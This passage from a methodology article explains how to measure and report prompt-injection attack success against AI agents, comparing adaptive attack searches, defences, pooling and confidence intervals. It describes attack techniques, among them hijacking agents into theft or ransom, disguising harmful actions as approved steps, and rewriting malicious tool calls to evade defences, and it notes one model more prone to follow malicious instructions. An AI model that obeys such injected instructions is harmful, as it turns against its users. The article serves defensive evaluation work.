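AutoPI has a fixed maximum number of attempts per case, and after each one it receives the benchmark's verdict, the visible record of the run and comments from a judge model. Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers at equal compute because attackers with the same number of attempts can use very different amounts, especially when the compute used to train some of them beforehand is included. MetaPI also improves its payloads step by step, then scores the result in the original environment.

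Genetic Search, one of the adaptive methods in He and colleagues' study, can run the agent up to 200 times per case. It stops when an attack succeeds, when it reaches that limit, or when the attacking model produces no new text.

### What a failed search means

A search can fail because the agent is robust or because the search is poor. For example, an ordinary safety-trained model used as the attacker may refuse to write injections. In Genetic Search, that refusal produces no new text and ends the search. A harness that recorded only the outcome would count the attacker's refusal as resistance by the agent. He et al. avoided this by using an attacking model with its refusals removed.

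Their selected cases also serve as a positive control. A simple fixed text had hijacked the undefended model in every case, so a strong search should have broken nearly all of them. The best adaptive method broke only 23 of 40 on Qwen3-4B and 14 of 40 on Llama 3.1 8B. So when these methods fail against a defended agent, a text that works may still exist. Letting the search try the known texts first would remove this particular gap.

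Some attack searches learn nothing because every attempt gets the same score. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, trained models to behave on a page with an injection as they would on a clean one. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, this cut the ASR of Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful payloads. For most combinations of model and defence, every payload earned a reward of zero. The attacking model therefore couldn't learn which payloads were more promising, and 80 failed attempts would have given it no more information than one.

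Dhouib and colleagues declined to report these runs as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks. PISmith can work elsewhere, as in He and colleagues' study, where it succeeded in 25% of the selected cases on undefended Qwen3-4B. One remedy is to give partial credit, as Genetic Search does by scoring each failed attempt from 0 to 10, but Dhouib and colleagues considered changes to PISmith's method outside the scope of their paper.

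Even a search that makes progress may spend its attempts on less effective techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker was restricted to one technique, imitating a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a more informative test, though it also found no rise in attack success. They tested Progent, the defence that restricts an agent's tool calls, using rules that a language model writes and can loosen during a task. Their adaptive attack was a single hand-written template that presented the harmful action as an approved step, to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it. They used the same cases in all three conditions, and the table gives averages over three runs.

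| Environment | No defence, standard text | Progent, standard text | Progent, adaptive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The fall from 25.8% to 4.2% is good evidence that Progent stops many of the standard attacks on this agent. But some of the fall may reflect a less capable agent, because the share of user tasks it completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

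The difference between 4.2% and 2.6% is much weaker evidence. The percentages fit 17 successes in 480 runs with the standard text and 13 with the adaptive one, and the adaptive text did slightly better in banking but worse in Slack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey, outweighing any advantage in getting past Progent. They did not test that explanation by running the adaptive text without the defence. If the text rarely worked on an undefended agent, its failure against Progent would be little evidence of how well the defence works.

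Narisetty and colleagues limit their conclusion to one small model and one kind of attack. They propose testing attacks that use only actions Progent already allows. Zhang and colleagues' task-tampering attacks, which Progent did little to stop, are similar.

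## Reporting the stress test separately from the main sweep

A main sweep and a stress test can produce very different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same model, for example 1% and 40%. Both can be correct, because the main sweep estimates how often a fixed list of texts succeeds against a standard profile, while the stress test estimates how often attacks succeed under harder conditions.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are safe to compare if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. Breaking the first condition is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The jailbreak study that kept the best of 392 responses to each request broke it by comparing its success rate of 89% with 31% for an older method that had only one response per request.

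The second condition can fail even when the scorer seems equally good on both sides of the comparison. In an example from the same paper, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The judge reports 46% success for one system and 60% for the other, because it misses more real successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. A stress test can cause the same problem if its rewritten payloads lead to behaviour that the scorer judges less accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

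### What pooling does to the numbers

Pooling the two sets of runs gives a rate that depends on how many of each the evaluator happened to run. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Main sweep | Stress test | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 1,100 (4.5%) |
| Model A, twice as many stress runs | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 90 of 1,200 (7.5%) |
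| Model B | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 of 1,020 (2.9%) |

Model A's pooled rate rises from 4.5% to 7.5% although the model hasn't changed. Model B does worse than Model A in both tests but has the lowest pooled rate, because it had fewer stress runs.

With fixed weights, the combined score would not depend on the number of runs. If the sweep counted for 90% and the stress test for 10%, Model A would score 4.9%. But that figure would describe real risk only if about one attack in ten were of the harder kind, and evaluators rarely know the true share.

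### What each table has to state

A reader can tell what an ASR estimates only if the table, or the text beside it, gives the following.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A developer updates the model and keeps the name |
| Agent profile, including which safeguards were on | A reader takes a result for one set-up as a result for the model |
| Payload set and its date | A low rate reflects old, well-known texts |
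| Decoding | Readers compare a greedy result with a sampled one |
| Attack budget | Readers compare success on one attempt with success within 15 |
| Scorer and its known errors | False alarms account for most of a 1% rate |
| Number of episodes in which the agent was exposed | Unread payloads look like resistance |
| Denominator | Readers confuse a share of attempts with a share of cases |
| How the evaluator chose the stress cases | Cases chosen because they had failed before raise the rate |
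| Performance on ordinary tasks | An agent that does nothing looks secure |

Results for each attacker goal are also useful. CAISI's average success rate of 57% covered five goals, including sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing and deleting the user's largest files, then demanding a ransom. Attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often than average, but CAISI warns against dismissing them, because a single success would do far more damage than an unwanted email.

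### Intervals and zero successes

A result of zero still leaves room for a real weakness. Suppose no attack succeeds in 200 independent episodes. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

A model with a true rate of 1% would produce no successes in 200 episodes about 13% of the time. When there are no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes, or 1.5% here. A two-sided 95% interval gives a slightly higher limit of 1.8%.

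The calculation assumes independent episodes, and benchmarks seldom have them. Suppose the 200 episodes consist of 10 payloads, each tried on 20 user tasks. If a payload either works on every task or on none, the evaluator has really made 10 observations, and the upper limit is about 26%. The truth will usually lie somewhere between those extremes. A standard correction replaces the number of episodes, n, with a smaller effective number:

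effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of episodes per payload and ρ is the correlation between results from episodes that share a payload. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, 200 episodes carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 4%. The evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a run with no successes, so they have to estimate it from other models in the sweep or state an assumption.

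When there are some successes, the evaluator can estimate a confidence interval by resampling whole groups of related episodes. David and Gervais (2026) did this in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, a study of agents that look for security flaws, which involved no prompt injection. With access to the source code, a single agent found and confirmed the flaw in 68.3% of 60 runs. Treating the runs as independent would give a 95% interval of about 56% to 79%, but they covered only 20 target programs, with three models tried on each. David and Gervais resampled the programs 10,000 times and got an interval of 50% to 85%. In an attack benchmark, the groups to resample would be payloads or attacker goals. This method doesn't work for zero successes, because every resample also contains zero.

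A main sweep also needs intervals for the differences between models, since two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. In the same study, when agents had no source code, a single agent confirmed the flaw in 33.3% of runs (interval 16.7% to 51.7%), and a set-up with three independent agents did so in 53.3% (interval 33.3% to 73.3%). On matched targets, the gain was 20.0 points (interval 8.3 to 33.3), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

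### A model report

The following report uses invented results for Model A from the pooling example. The first table covers the main sweep.

| Main sweep | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, release of 1 September 2026 |
| Agent profile | Standard system prompt, asks before making payments, no injection filter |
| Payloads | One fixed text, published in June 2024 |
| Decoding | Temperature 0 |
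| Attack budget | One attempt per case |
| Scorer | A program that checks accounts and sent messages; no errors in 100 hand-checked runs |
| Cases | All 1,000 (25 attacker's goals, each with 40 user tasks) |
| Exposed | 900 of 1,000 episodes |
| Successes | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%), or 10 of 900 exposed (1.1%) |
| Successes by goal | 6, 3 and 1 on three goals, none on the other 22 |
| 95% interval | 0% to about 2.5%, from resampling goals |
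| Ordinary tasks completed | 34 of 40 |

According to this table, the June 2024 text succeeded in 1.0% of the benchmark's cases against Model A with this profile. Evaluators can compare that rate with other models' rates in the same sweep. Because the sweep tried only one text, the rate doesn't show that Model A resists 99% of prompt injections.

The stress test keeps the same agent but lets an attacker rewrite the text.

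| Stress test | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, release of 1 September 2026 |
| Agent profile | Same as in the main sweep |
| Payloads | Written by an attacking model during the test, September 2026 |
| Decoding | Temperature 0 |
| Attack budget | Up to 20 attempts per case, with a rewrite after each failure |
| Scorer | Same program; one false alarm in 100 hand-checked runs |
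| Cases | 100, drawn at random before the test (four user tasks for each goal) |
| Exposed at least once | 95 of 100 cases |
| Successes | 40 of 100 cases (40%), or 40 of 95 exposed (42%) |
| Successes by goal | At least one on 16 of the 25 goals |
| 95% interval | About 25% to 55%, from resampling goals |
| Original text on the same cases | 1 of 100 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 34 of 40 |

We can claim only that this attacker, with up to 20 attempts, broke about 40% of cases drawn at random from the benchmark. Comparing the two tables using the row for the original text shows that the 100 cases were not unusually easy to attack, so the rise to 40% must come from the rewriting and the extra attempts.

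### How three papers keep their extra tests apart

David and Gervais ran 600 core runs on their 20 small target programs and another 60 on two much larger ones, each with more than 10,000 lines of code and many distractions. They report the extra runs only in an appendix and say that two targets are "not enough to redefine the benchmark headline". That is sensible, because the results of those 60 runs could depend heavily on the quirks of two programs.

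Placing the two results side by side makes more sense when the extra test covers more cases. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to repeatedly rewrite an agent's scaffold so that it resists injections better. Their main benchmark, AgentDyn, has 648 episodes, including 560 with attacks and 88 that test whether the agent can still do legitimate work. A separate search produced 82 adaptive attacks, and the paper describes tests with these as a supplement to the 648 episodes. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. ROPE and CaMeL are existing defences.

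| Defence | ASR, benchmark attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks | User tasks completed under benchmark attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 of 560 (32.1%) | 58 of 82 (70.7%) | 60.9% |
| Evolved scaffold | 5 of 560 (0.9%) | 15 of 82 (18.3%) | 63.4% |
| ROPE | 25 of 560 (4.5%) | 3 of 82 (3.7%) | 46.1% |
| CaMeL | 0 of 560 (0.0%) | 0 of 82 (0.0%) | 0.0% |

The evolved scaffold does better than ROPE on the benchmark attacks and worse on the adaptive ones. Pooling the two sets of attacks would give 3.1% for the evolved scaffold and 4.4% for ROPE, hiding the reversal. The last column is just as important because CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the users' tasks.

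The adaptive column is not a fair comparison of the defences. The search generated its attacks against scaffolds that had resisted the original ones, which probably makes the evolved scaffold look worse. But Wang and colleagues also used the attacks to guide later changes to the scaffolds, which probably makes the evolved scaffold look better. They say they do not treat these results as held-out measurements. The search also kept only attacks that had already succeeded once, so 18.3% is not the chance that a new adaptive attack would work.

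*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem, in which a tool behaves normally until the agent makes a particular kind of call. The defences it tests must approve or reject the agent's final call. An auxiliary stress test used 100 recorded episodes, 46 with a malicious final call and 54 with a harmless one. A language model rewrote the details of the malicious calls to make them look less suspicious. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

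| Defence | Malicious calls approved, original | Malicious calls approved, rewritten | Harmless calls rejected, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPMark direct | 1 of 46 (2.2%) | 37 of 46 (80.4%) | 46.3% |
| ToolShield | 5 of 46 (10.9%) | 10 of 46 (21.7%) | 0.0% |
| BlueCodeAgent | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 30 of 46 (65.2%) | 0.0% and 1.9% |

MCPMark direct looks safest on the original attacks, though it also rejects almost half of the harmless calls. On the rewritten attacks it is the worst of the three. Yan and colleagues keep these results in an appendix because they come from an earlier set-up and use an older overall score. Separating them discourages a misleading comparison with the paper's main results, where ToolShield approved every malicious call. The gap between that 100% and the 10.9% here can't be attributed to stronger attacks alone, because the episodes and the information given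 to ToolShield also differed.

The rewritten attacks were not harder for every defence. The paper's own defence, running on Qwen3-8B, missed 23.1% of original attacks in a later test but only 1.0% of rewritten ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that the rewriting left patterns that this defence could detect. Evaluators should therefore report how they made the stress attacks, not just call them "strong".

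### Attempts and safeguards in system cards

Developers publish many new models with a system card, a report on testing and safety. Anthropic's cards give some prompt-injection results by number of attempts. The table lists figures from these cards for four models, as reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026).

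| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

Attack success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5 on the same benchmark. This is a much better comparison than the one between Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, which had a success rate of 33.6% within 10 attempts, because the benchmark also appears to have changed between those two models. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the newer benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible result.

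One model's single-attempt success rate can vary widely between tests. Opus 4.8's rate was 0.5% on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, according to figures published with Opus 5. VentureBeat reported that, in Opus 4.8's system card, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with safeguards on. For Opus 4.6 in graphical computer use, safeguards lowered success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. If a report leaves out the test, the attempt budget or the safeguards, almost any of these numbers could be presented as a model's success rate.

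The denominator can be just as confusing. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The reported ASR of 1.4% is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded, not the share of environments the attacker broke. If the attacker used every attempt, that rate could mean that nearly every environment failed once or that a few failed many times. The table's 63% for Opus 4.5 also allows 100 attempts, but it is the chance that at least one succeeds.

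The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own browser software. If the scenarios are independent, the success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% for similar scenarios, attackers and safeguards. The result is strong evidence about that product, but weaker evidence about the same model in another company's agent.

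The latest cards keep these distinctions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the agentic safety tests ran without the extra safeguards used in production. It reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Separate tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, gave different results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of graphical computer use. Averaging the two tests would have hidden where the remaining weakness was.

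Anthropic's Opus 5 card gives comparable figures for OpenAI's models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% on GPT-5.5. According to TechFeed, this benchmark has 28 scenarios, which is too few for the 0.8-point difference to mean much. The gap between Sol and Opus 5, which had a 2.0% rate, is much larger, but Sol's result comes from a competitor's report, so a buyer would want to know whether both models had comparable agent profiles and safeguards. This is harder to check because, according to VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.8, other developers' cards did not break down prompt-injection results by type of environment.

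### Two objections to separate reporting

Reporting the stress test in a separate table can hide an alarming result. A reader who skips the appendix of *Trust No Tool* will miss that one defence went from approving 2.2% of malicious calls to 80.4%. An appendix is reasonable for a test with two targets or an outdated set-up, but a stress result that could change someone's decision belongs in the summary, next to the main sweep's result.

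Pooling would hide the stress-test result more thoroughly. In the invented example, it turns a 40% ASR into 4.5%, and a developer could lower the pooled figure further just by running more easy cases. It would fall to 1.4% with 10,000 sweep episodes at the same 1% rate.

The other objection is that stress figures mislead because nobody deploys an agent under the conditions tested. This can be valid when a stress test changes the agent's profile as well as the attack, such as a test that forbids a banking assistant from asking questions when the deployed assistant always asks before sending money. It does not apply to a test like the one in the model report, which changes only the attack.

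Such a test can still reveal a weakness worth fixing. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from most of their argument, because an example of harmful behaviour can be valuable even if nobody claims to know how often it occurs. The evaluator can report the attack that worked, describe the unusual profile and run the same attack on the profile that people use. If it works there too, the objection no longer applies to that attack. If it fails, the confirmation step may be all that stops it, which is useful for the developer to know before anyone removes that step.
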